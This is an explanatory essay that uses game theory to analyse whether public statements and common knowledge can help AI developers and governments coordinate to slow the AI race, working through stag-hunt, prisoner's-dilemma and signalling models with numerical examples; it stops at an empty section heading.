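# Common Knowledge and Public Statements in the AI Race

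## Why a developer's pace depends on what it expects of its rivals

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many of the people building these systems worry about the speed of the race. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

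"Common knowledge" has an exact meaning in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. If Schulman meant it that way, he was making a claim about people's beliefs rather than about AI. Many people in the industry already thought the race might one day need to be slowed, but they could not be sure how many others agreed, or whether those others knew that their view was shared. On Schulman's account, the letter is useful because it removes that uncertainty, even if readers learn nothing new about the technology.

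The signatories said publicly that coordination might be needed, but none of them promised to slow down. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for separating the groundwork for a later slowdown from a demand for one now. He also took the letter as strong evidence that there was more support than people had thought, which is the kind of change in belief that Schulman was describing.

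Racing means developing AI capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. Pacing means holding capability development to a rate that safety work can match. A pause is the extreme case of pacing, and not everyone who wants a slower race wants one. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

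### Who is waiting for whom

A chief executive who would like to slow down needs to expect rival companies to slow by a similar amount and to keep doing so. Amodei (2026), in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sorted his proposals by whose cooperation they need. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, regardless of what anyone else did, but this step does not by itself slow Anthropic down. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries, and a worldwide arrangement would need governments to take part, including China's. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quoted Amodei as writing that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows.

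A researcher who presses her employer to slow down has to expect researchers elsewhere to do the same, because otherwise the only result is that her own company falls behind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in a comment on a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, thought the scheme would work only if countries carried it out internationally. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more hopeful. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that he both hopes and expects that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. Because of his position, his forecast is also evidence for others who are trying to predict whether developers will slow down.

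Investors have to expect that a slower company will not simply lose its customers to a faster one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the industry as an outright race for market share and investors' cash, which Anthropic was winning as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI postponed its own share offering, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was because of the amount of safety work left to do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed the profit motive, foreign competition and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

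The US government would have to expect China to hold back too. Newsday reported that when Trump called off a signing event for an executive order on AI, he told reporters he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins." To hold back, a president who believes that would have to change both his forecast of China's behavior and his view of what winning is worth, and the second is a matter of payoffs rather than expectations.

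Beijing would have to expect American restraint to be real and not a way of locking in an American lead. Amodei's September essay did not help, because in it he called for both a global slowdown and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning fearmongering and "vicious competition" and calling for cooperation. The article also noted that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Both sides are therefore concerned, but neither government has much reason yet to count on the other's concern.

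### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and equilibrium

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class of students who all know that the instructor will be late. Each student might still think she is the only one who knows. Then one student remarks aloud that the instructor said he would be late again. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but the fact is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

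Nobody knows a rival's plans for certain, so the race depends mostly on beliefs held with some degree of confidence. Schulman's comment concerns second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe.

Whether a party's expectations of others should affect its choice depends on the game. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A prisoner's dilemma has only one. In the standard story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. A robber needs to know only his own payoffs to work this out, so he doesn't have to consider what his partner is thinking.

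In the stag hunt, by contrast, each of two hunters can go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave a hare the value 3, a share of a stag 4, and a lone attempt at a stag 0. Each hunter does best by doing what the other does, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The first is better for both hunters, but hunting hare is safer, and a rational hunter cannot choose without a view of what his partner will do. If he thinks the chances are even, he goes for the hare, because hunting stag is then worth 2 on average, less than the certain 3 from a hare. Economists also call this an assurance game, because each hunter lacks assurance about what the other will do.

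### The payoffs and the two-thirds threshold

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between pacing and racing without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Mutual pacing is best for both companies (4), because both still advance and safety work keeps up. A developer that races while its rival paces gains a lead but also faces the dangers of a system it does not fully control (3). If both race, they face the same dangers and neither gains a lead (2). A developer that paces alone loses its position and still faces the risks its rival creates (0). This is a stag hunt in the slightly looser sense that Skyrms allows, where a hare hunter does a little better if the other hunter does not compete for the hares.

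Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will pace. A's expected payoff from each choice is the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{pace: } 4p + 0(1-p) = 4p \qquad\qquad \text{race: } 3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$$

Pacing is at least as good as racing when $4p \ge 2 + p$, that is, when $p \ge 2/3$. A developer with these payoffs paces only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is at least two-thirds.

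Comparing A's two possible mistakes is a quicker way to get the two-thirds threshold. If A races and its rival paces, A gets 3 when it could have had 4, a loss of 1. If A paces and its rival races, A loses 2. The second loss is twice the first, so A wants odds of at least two to one that its rival will pace before it paces too. With Skyrms's numbers for the hunters, the corresponding losses are 1 and 3, and the threshold is three-quarters.

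Now suppose each developer is 60% confident that the other will pace. Each prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, but its expected payoff is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from pacing and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from racing. So both race and get 2 instead of 4, even though neither is greedy or careless and neither misjudges the danger of AI. At 70% confidence, the expected payoff is 2.8 from pacing and 2.7 from racing, so both would pace. Developers might hope to raise confidence by that much with a public statement.

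Developer A will slow down only if it is confident enough that its rival B will too. Telling A that B would like a slower race does not give A that confidence, because A can already suppose this and can also work out what B will do. Suppose A is 60% confident that B will slow down, then learns that B is only 60% confident in A, which is too low for B to slow down. A can then predict that B will race, and A's own confidence collapses. To stay above the threshold, A has to think it likely that B is confident enough in A, which means thinking it likely that B thinks A is confident enough in B, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same regress for a couple who lose each other in a department store and must each guess on which floor the other will look. Common knowledge that both will follow a given plan is enough to stop the regress.

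More rivals make the problem worse. Skyrms cites David Hume's remark that two neighbors may agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand could hardly manage it. Even four rivals can be too many. Suppose one rival racing is enough to spoil the result, and a developer is 90% sure that each of its four rivals will pace. If the rivals choose independently, the developer's confidence that all four will pace is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just below the two-thirds confidence it needs in order to pace, so it races.

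### When no change of expectation helps

All of this depends on the payoff for racing against a pacer, which is 3 in the table. The payoff might instead be 5, for example if a developer thinks that a clear lead would win it the whole market or give its country a decisive advantage. Racing would then be worth $5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p$, while pacing would still be worth $4p$.

| A's confidence that B will pace | Pacing | Racing, if a lead over a pacer is worth 3 | Racing, if it is worth 5 |
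|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In the last column, a developer always does better by racing, even if it is certain that its rival will pace. The same is true of the rival, so both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 each they would get by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A letter that created perfect common knowledge of everyone's good intentions would achieve nothing here, because well-informed developers would still do better to break their word.

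Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, uses two men in a rowboat to show when one person's best choice depends on what he expects of another. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if the other does and needs to know what the other intends. If each man has his own pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row whatever the other does. Without the dinner, each does better to leave the rowing to the other, whatever the other does.

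Much of the argument about slowing AI is about which kind of strategic game the developers are in. People who favor racing tend to treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this as a central tenet of their position and disputes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a formal model in which developers can be in any of three kinds of game, depending among other things on how great the risk of disaster is.

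The prisoner's dilemma table describes a single choice, but real developers choose repeatedly, and Skyrms (2001) shows that repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose each developer paces until its rival races, and then races in every later round. With the payoff of 5, a developer that races against such a rival gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, whereas it would have got 4 in every round by pacing. If the chance of another round is always better than one in three, pacing yields more, and the game is again a stag hunt, with two equilibria and a need for trust. But the threat of retaliation deters a developer only if its rival will notice that it has raced. The threat also fails if the first lead decides everything, because there is then no later round in which to retaliate.

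A public statement can slow the race only if the payoffs make slowing down the better choice for a developer that is confident its rivals will do the same.

The rivals also have to believe the statement, and they have some reason not to. Even with the original payoffs, a developer that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races too, so it benefits when the rival believes its false promise to pace. David Sacks, a former Trump official, voiced a similar suspicion in September when, as Berkowitz reported, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their appeals were a bid to capture the regulators.

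The developers also have to be able to see whether the others comply. This is why Amodei called his embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities for a while.

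## When the payoffs leave room for expectations to matter

Payoffs determine whether a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and a table of illustrative numbers cannot show where those payoffs come from. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, derive the payoffs in their model from how fast profits grow with capability, how fast safety work advances, and how dangerous it is for capability to get ahead of safety work.

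### Two companies and a safety level

In their model, each of two companies chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is the running total of its past speeds. The level of safety work rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1, so a company that races gains capability faster than safety work advances. Pacing means developing at speed *g*, which keeps capability level with safety work.

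The danger depends only on the more advanced company. There is none while its capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) stays the same or rises as the company gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. During a pause, existing systems stay dangerous until safety work catches up with them.

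Alpha (α) is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and beta (β) is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Alpha is larger than beta, so both companies earn more when they advance together. The discount rate *r* measures how much less a company values profit the later it comes. Since the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting at the safety level worth the same to the companies as under the actual, changing hazard.

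### The price of slowing down, together and alone

Suppose the two companies are level with each other and with safety. Pacing means going slower than racing by 1 − *g*. If both companies slow, each loses (1 − *g*)α of profit growth from its own slower progress and regains (1 − *g*)β from its rival's slower progress, for a net loss of (1 − *g*)(α − β). Now suppose one company is slightly ahead and slows while its rival keeps racing. It avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead, but it loses the full (1 − *g*)α because its rival hasn't slowed.

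The paper's main theorem compares the effective hazard with these two values. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate it with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Range in the example | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two prices | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

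The effective hazard in the example is 0.9. Avoiding it is worth the price of slowing together (0.5) but not the price of slowing alone (1.0), so the companies pace if each expects the other to pace, and race if each expects the other to race. They are not indifferent between the two. For each unit of current profit, pacing together forever is worth

$$\frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.4$$

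and racing together is worth

$$\frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + 0.9} = \frac{1}{2.9} \approx 0.345$$

When the hazard is below 0.5, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, though the rest of the world might prefer that they pace. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint. Assurances are useless to such companies, and so are threats. Fudenberg and Koh also let companies punish any departure from pacing by racing forever, and permanent pacing is possible under exactly the same condition as before. When the hazard is above 1.0, assurances are unnecessary, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that is certain to race.

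So the middle range is the only one where a public signal can tip the outcome by changing expectations. A statement that changed the companies' estimate of the hazard might move them from one range to another, but it would do so by persuading them about the danger of AI, not by reassuring a rival.

The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide. If one company's progress didn't reduce the other's profits, β would be zero, the two prices would be equal, and expectations would never matter. The coordination problem in this model therefore comes from commercial rivalry.

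Reaching the middle range takes a lot of danger, though. Hazards and growth rates can be compared directly because both are measured per unit of time. If slowing would reduce a company's annual profit growth by 20 percentage points when its rival slowed too, and by 50 points when it slowed alone, expectations would matter only if racing carried an effective hazard of between 20% and 50% a year. The hazard has to be this high because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

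Safety research can sometimes stop racing from being an equilibrium, which no statement can do. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the safety level. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss from slowing alone falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. But when the hazard grows steadily with how far capability exceeds the safety level, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing company's capability.

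### Why the leader does not go first

In the worked example, the leader starts at the safety level, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader is safe and its profit stays flat, because its own progress adds exactly as much as the follower's progress takes away.

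The value of slowing down depends on what the rival does once it has caught up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader goes back to racing too, having given up its lead for a short period of safety. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, this is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing all along, so a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will race. But if the rival paces after catching up, the same formulas value the slowdown at 0.3699. Compared with racing all along, the leader therefore loses about 1.5% by slowing down if the rival races and gains about 7% if the rival paces. Slowing down is worth the risk if the leader thinks the probability that the rival will pace is above about 17%.

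That is much less than the two-thirds that a developer needed in the simple payoff table, where each developer made one choice and could not change it. Here, a leader that slows down can watch what its rival does and start racing again at once, so it loses little if slowing down was a mistake.

The size of the lead makes a big difference to this calculation. The table applies the same formulas to longer head starts.

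| Leader's head start | Slows, rival keeps racing | Slows, rival then paces | Races throughout | Confidence needed to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 | 0.3448 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.3368 | 0.3534 | 0.3448 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.3352 | 0.3444 | 0.3448 | No confidence is enough |

A leader with a head start of 0.3 would rather race than slow down at once, even if it were certain that its rival would pace after catching up, because it would have to wait too long and give away too much. If safety work has fallen far behind, the leader also races, and does so forever, even in the pacing equilibrium. A public signal can therefore work only if the hazard is in the middle range and the companies are close to each other and not too far ahead of safety work.

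The model doesn't explain how two companies that are racing could switch to pacing. Each equilibrium is a pattern that continues because both companies expect it to, and the theorem shows only which patterns can last. A joint announcement might bring about the switch, but the model would have to be extended to include one.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, describes a way to end a race without an announcement. In that model a company can only race or stop for good, and its rival sees immediately when it stops. After one company has stopped, the other is deciding alone, and beyond a certain level of technology its best choice is to stop as well. Either company can count on this, so either can end the race by stopping. The permanence of the stop matters, since in the September model, where a company can resume whenever it likes, a visible pause is not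 enough to rule out the racing equilibrium.

### The case that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the best-known argument that no pact could hold in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. A government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see this. Each side would then be tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear that the other was about to. He concludes that any arms control equilibrium would be "extremely unstable" and that the democracies should instead build a healthy lead and could use part of it to work on safety.

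*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash at length before disagreeing with him. Ash also compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, which makes deterrence possible. But those who fear superintelligence believe that building it is already the dangerous act, so a country that keeps its promise not to build it has nothing to retaliate with. If the other side secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps it under control, that side wins outright. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each sabotages the other although cooperation would bring the highest growth.

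These arguments depend on a racer pulling ahead before anyone can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies see each other's progress and react at once, so they can always sustain pacing if they prefer it to racing together, though this result is weaker when progress is hidden.

### The assumption that separates the two sides

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, expresses the disagreement as one inequality. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates,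 both suffer a harm *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a "coordination game" (the paper's term), with the same structure as the stag hunt.

With illustrative values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 1/4, accelerating alone raises the expected prize by 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the result depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 2.

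| One country's payoff | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does. With a cost of 3, each wants to do what the other does. It will hold back only if it believes the other will too with probability at least 2/*c*, where *c* is the cost. That threshold is two-thirds when *c* is 3 and one-fifth when *c* is 10. It never falls to zero, because a country that holds back alone still bears the full cost in this model, so no level of danger makes holding back alone worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard does make it worthwhile for the leader.

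So the two sides disagree about whether the gain from racing against a rival that holds back exceeds the danger the racer brings on itself. A decisive advantage makes *A* − *B* large, and easy breakout makes *x* small. Both push the game toward a prisoner's dilemma, but a large enough *c* outweighs them.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They conclude that the race is nonetheless a trust dilemma, because these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A state that cares about survival and sees its rival about to gain such an advantage has a reason to go to war first, and a racing state might lose control of the superintelligence it builds.

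According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, racing against a rival that has stopped is a mistake if the chance of losing control of the AI is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from losing control. If the harm is nine times the value of winning, the threshold is 10%. If they are equal, it is 50%, which is close to the figure Ash had in mind.

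The harm from losing the race to a rival does not appear in this formula, so the fear of a Chinese victory cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make trust much harder. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% and the harm from losing control is nine times the value of winning. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country will stop only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing the race is five times as bad, it must be at least 71% confident.

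### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, too, two states choose between racing and pausing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They express the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

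When the two states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. A state will pause if its rival pauses once it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause even if its rival races once that ratio reaches 8.9. The authors call the range between these thresholds the world of Trust, where each state needs assurance that the other will pause. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure a sprint would succeed has less reason to sprint.

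If one state is well ahead, it may want to pause while the one behind wants to race. For example, if the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the front-runner pauses whatever its rival does and the laggard races whatever the front-runner does, so neither state's promises would change what the other does.

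Fudenberg and Koh find nearly the reverse, since in their model the company with a long lead is the one that can't be persuaded to slow down. The results differ because the two models reward a lead differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, there is a single prize at the end, which a state that is far ahead will probably win even at a safe pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns extra profit from its lead every day and loses that profit as the follower catches up. An AI developer could plausibly be in either position, so it isn't obvious whether leaders or laggards would be harder to bring into an agreement.

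The "moratorium" here is also milder than the word suggests. When both states pause, one of them still obtains superintelligence, but does so safely. The result therefore supports pacing more directly than it supports a ban. The authors think the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but they expect it to grow as governments and the public become more worried about losing control.

### What racing reveals about the payoffs

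Developers' behavior does not show which game they are in. Rational players race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they also race in a stag hunt if they don't trust each other. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people visibly racing does not show that going fast is good for them, even selfishly.

Their words are somewhat more informative. Fudenberg and Koh open their July paper with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure all his rivals would join, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that. A preference for everyone pausing fits either game, since players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather everyone held back. Hassabis's answer is better evidence of a stag hunt because it concerns what he would do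 if he were sure of the others, though the question was hypothetical.

### When the parties disagree about the danger

All of these models simplify the situation in ways that make agreement look easier, such as including only two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once a market passes a critical size, companies race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

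The players also understand the game the same way, and each knows that the other is rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh relax the second assumption by letting each company suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, racing until disaster strikes is the only equilibrium, even when both companies are rational and would prefer to stop. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

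The assumption furthest from reality is that everyone agrees on the size of the risk. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both leave differing perceptions of it to future work. This is a particular problem for the RAND paper, which concludes that countries will keep accelerating until there are coordination mechanisms grounded in common knowledge of the global risks. Its model can't show what such knowledge would add, because the countries in the model have that knowledge from the start.

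Their payoffs can still show the effect of disagreement about the danger. Suppose one country thinks the shared cost is 3 and the other thinks it is 1. The unworried country accelerates whatever happens. The worried country can predict this, so it accelerates too, because holding back alone would give it a payoff of 1 instead of 3. One unworried country is therefore enough to produce a race, and a promise from the worried one doesn't change that. Only changing the unworried country's mind about the danger would help.

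Uncertainty about a rival's opinion can have the same effect. Suppose both countries think the cost is 3, but each sees only a 60% chance that the other puts it above 2. Each needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will hold back, but neither can be more than 60% confident, so both accelerate. Neither country is mistaken about AI, and if each learned the other's estimate, holding back would become an equilibrium. But neither will learn it by watching the other, because a worried country that expects to be the only one worried accelerates just as an unworried one would.

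## Why doubts that everyone holds privately are not enough

Game theorists have shown that talking in private may not be enough for two developers who both fear the race but are unsure of each other. A private message leaves each developer uncertain about what the other has heard, and each one's choice depends on that as well as on the danger.

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used common knowledge to explain how people keep to a shared practice such as a language, where each person's best choice depends on what the others expect. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, formalized the idea and proved that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot have common knowledge that they now give different probabilities to the same event. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) applied the idea to social life more broadly. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*,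 cite the book's finding that sellers of goods with a social side are more likely to pay a high price per viewer to advertise to a large audience.

### An exchange of private messages

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that people can know a great deal about each other's knowledge and still act as if they knew nothing. Its example can be adapted to two AI developers, A and B. At first, both think there is a 90% chance that pacing is worthwhile, meaning that the payoffs are those in the original stag hunt table (4, 3, 2 and 0). If pacing is not worthwhile, racing against a pacer is worth 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

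A then tests its newest system and learns which case is true. If pacing is worthwhile, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. The network loses each message with a small probability *e*, say 1%. Each developer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent and received, and then chooses to pace or race.

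| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pacing is not worthwhile, and A sends nothing | 10% |
| A's first message gets lost | 0.900% |
| B's first confirmation gets lost | 0.891% |
| A's second message gets lost | 0.882% |
| B's second confirmation gets lost | 0.873% |
| The exchange goes on for longer | 86.5% |

If B receives nothing, either A sent nothing or A's first message got lost. The prior probabilities are 10% and 0.9%, so B is about 92% sure that A sent nothing and is racing, and B races too.

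Now suppose A has sent its first message and heard nothing back. Either the message got lost, which has probability *e*, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The chance that A's own message was the one that got lost is therefore

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)e} = \frac{1}{2-e}$$

or 50.25% when *e* is 1%. It is always more than half, because B's confirmation can get lost only if A's message has first got through. If A's message got lost, B is racing. A's confidence that B will pace is therefore at most 49.75%. It needs to be two-thirds, so A races, even though it knows that pacing is worthwhile.

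B can predict this. Suppose B has received A's first message, sent a confirmation and heard nothing more. There is again a 50.25% chance that the confirmation got lost, in which case A is still waiting for its first reply and is racing. So B races too. The same argument applies to A after one confirmation, to B after two messages, and so on. However many messages have arrived, the developer waiting for a reply thinks it more likely than not that its last message got lost, and it races.

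When pacing is worthwhile, the exchange averages 100 messages. By then A knows that B knows that A knows, and so on for dozens of levels, that pacing is worthwhile, yet both still race. A more reliable network doesn't help, because as *e* shrinks, the waiting developer's doubt falls toward one-half but never below it.

Suppose instead that A presents its test results at a meeting that B attends. Each developer can see that the other is there, so neither needs to send a confirmation. It is now common knowledge that pacing is worthwhile, and pacing together is an equilibrium. Racing together is still an equilibrium, so the meeting makes pacing possible but not certain. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on Rubinstein's game, finds that the problem can persist when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all together. Meetings between pairs of companies may therefore fail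 where one meeting of all of them would work.

The confirmations are part of the problem. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, consider a version in which A sends one message and B never replies. A is then 99% sure that B has received the message. If B plans to pace when it hears from A, A does best to pace too, and would do so even if the network lost almost a third of all messages. Because A isn't expecting a reply, silence no longer makes A doubt that the message arrived.

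Morris and Shin show that an unreliable network causes the failure only if the two sides also have different interests and cannot bind themselves to a plan before the messages start. A single owner of both companies could order A to pace whenever the tests called for it and B to pace once it received the first message, and accept a 1% risk of a mismatch.

Uncertain timing can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a message always arrives, either at once or after a short delay, but the two sides have no shared clock. Neither wants to act alone, so each plans to wait until the other has probably started, and neither ever starts. A public agreement that names a starting date would avoid this.

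### How much common belief is enough

Real announcements don't create perfect common knowledge, since a rival may not have read a statement or may not believe it. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the approximate version that Morris and Shin use. Something is common *p*-belief if each person gives it a probability of at least *p*, each is at least that confident that the others do so, and so on at every further level.

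The *p* that developers need is the threshold set by their payoffs, which is two-thirds in the 4/3/2/0 table. Suppose each developer plans to pace whenever there is common two-thirds-belief that pacing is worthwhile. When that common belief exists, each is at least two-thirds confident that it exists, and therefore that the other will pace, which is just enough to make pacing its best choice.

To establish common belief without checking the levels one at a time, it is enough to find an event that, whenever it happens, makes everyone at least two-thirds sure both that it has happened and that pacing is worthwhile. For example, if two companies have both read a safety report that convinces them, and each is 90% sure that the other has read it and been convinced, they have common 0.9-belief, well above the level needed in the table. Rubinstein's exchange contains no such event. Morris and Shin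 show that it never produces common *p*-belief that pacing is worthwhile for any *p* of one-half or more.

Private information can even make coordination harder. Before A ran its tests, neither developer knew anything the other didn't, and both were 90% sure that pacing was worthwhile. This was common 0.9-belief, so they could have paced together. The tests and messages gave them better information but left them unable to use it. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a similar example in which two people share a near-certainty, but after each learns a little more in private, it is no longer even common 0.5-belief.

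Private doubts can be enough if the threshold is below one-half. Morris and Shin report that if something has prior probability 1 − δ, and *p* is below one-half, then the chance that it is common *p*-belief is at least

$$1 - \delta\,\frac{1-p}{1-2p}$$

however badly the parties communicate. With a 90% prior and a threshold of one-fifth, which is the threshold in RAND's model when the shared cost of racing is 10, this is about 87%. Developers who feared a race that much could therefore often pace without any public signal. But the formula assumes that they start from the same beliefs. If Aumann's theorem applies to AI companies, those that go on disagreeing openly about the danger did not.

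Two developers may also find it harder to agree on a speed than on whether to pace at all. Morris and Shin illustrate this with two friends who want to meet somewhere along a street. An outdoor bar at one end suits dry days, and a restaurant at the other suits wet ones. One friend can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. On a dry day, the first moves slightly toward the restaurant in case the forecast wrongly predicted rain. The second adjusts for this, the first adjusts in response, and the only stable plan is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather.

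Developers who want to match each other's speed but measure the danger privately could similarly end up with a speed that doesn't respond to the danger. The example is extreme because the friends care about even the smallest mismatch, but it is still a reason to prefer a simple public limit to a rule that each company applies using its own measurements.

### Small differences in private estimates

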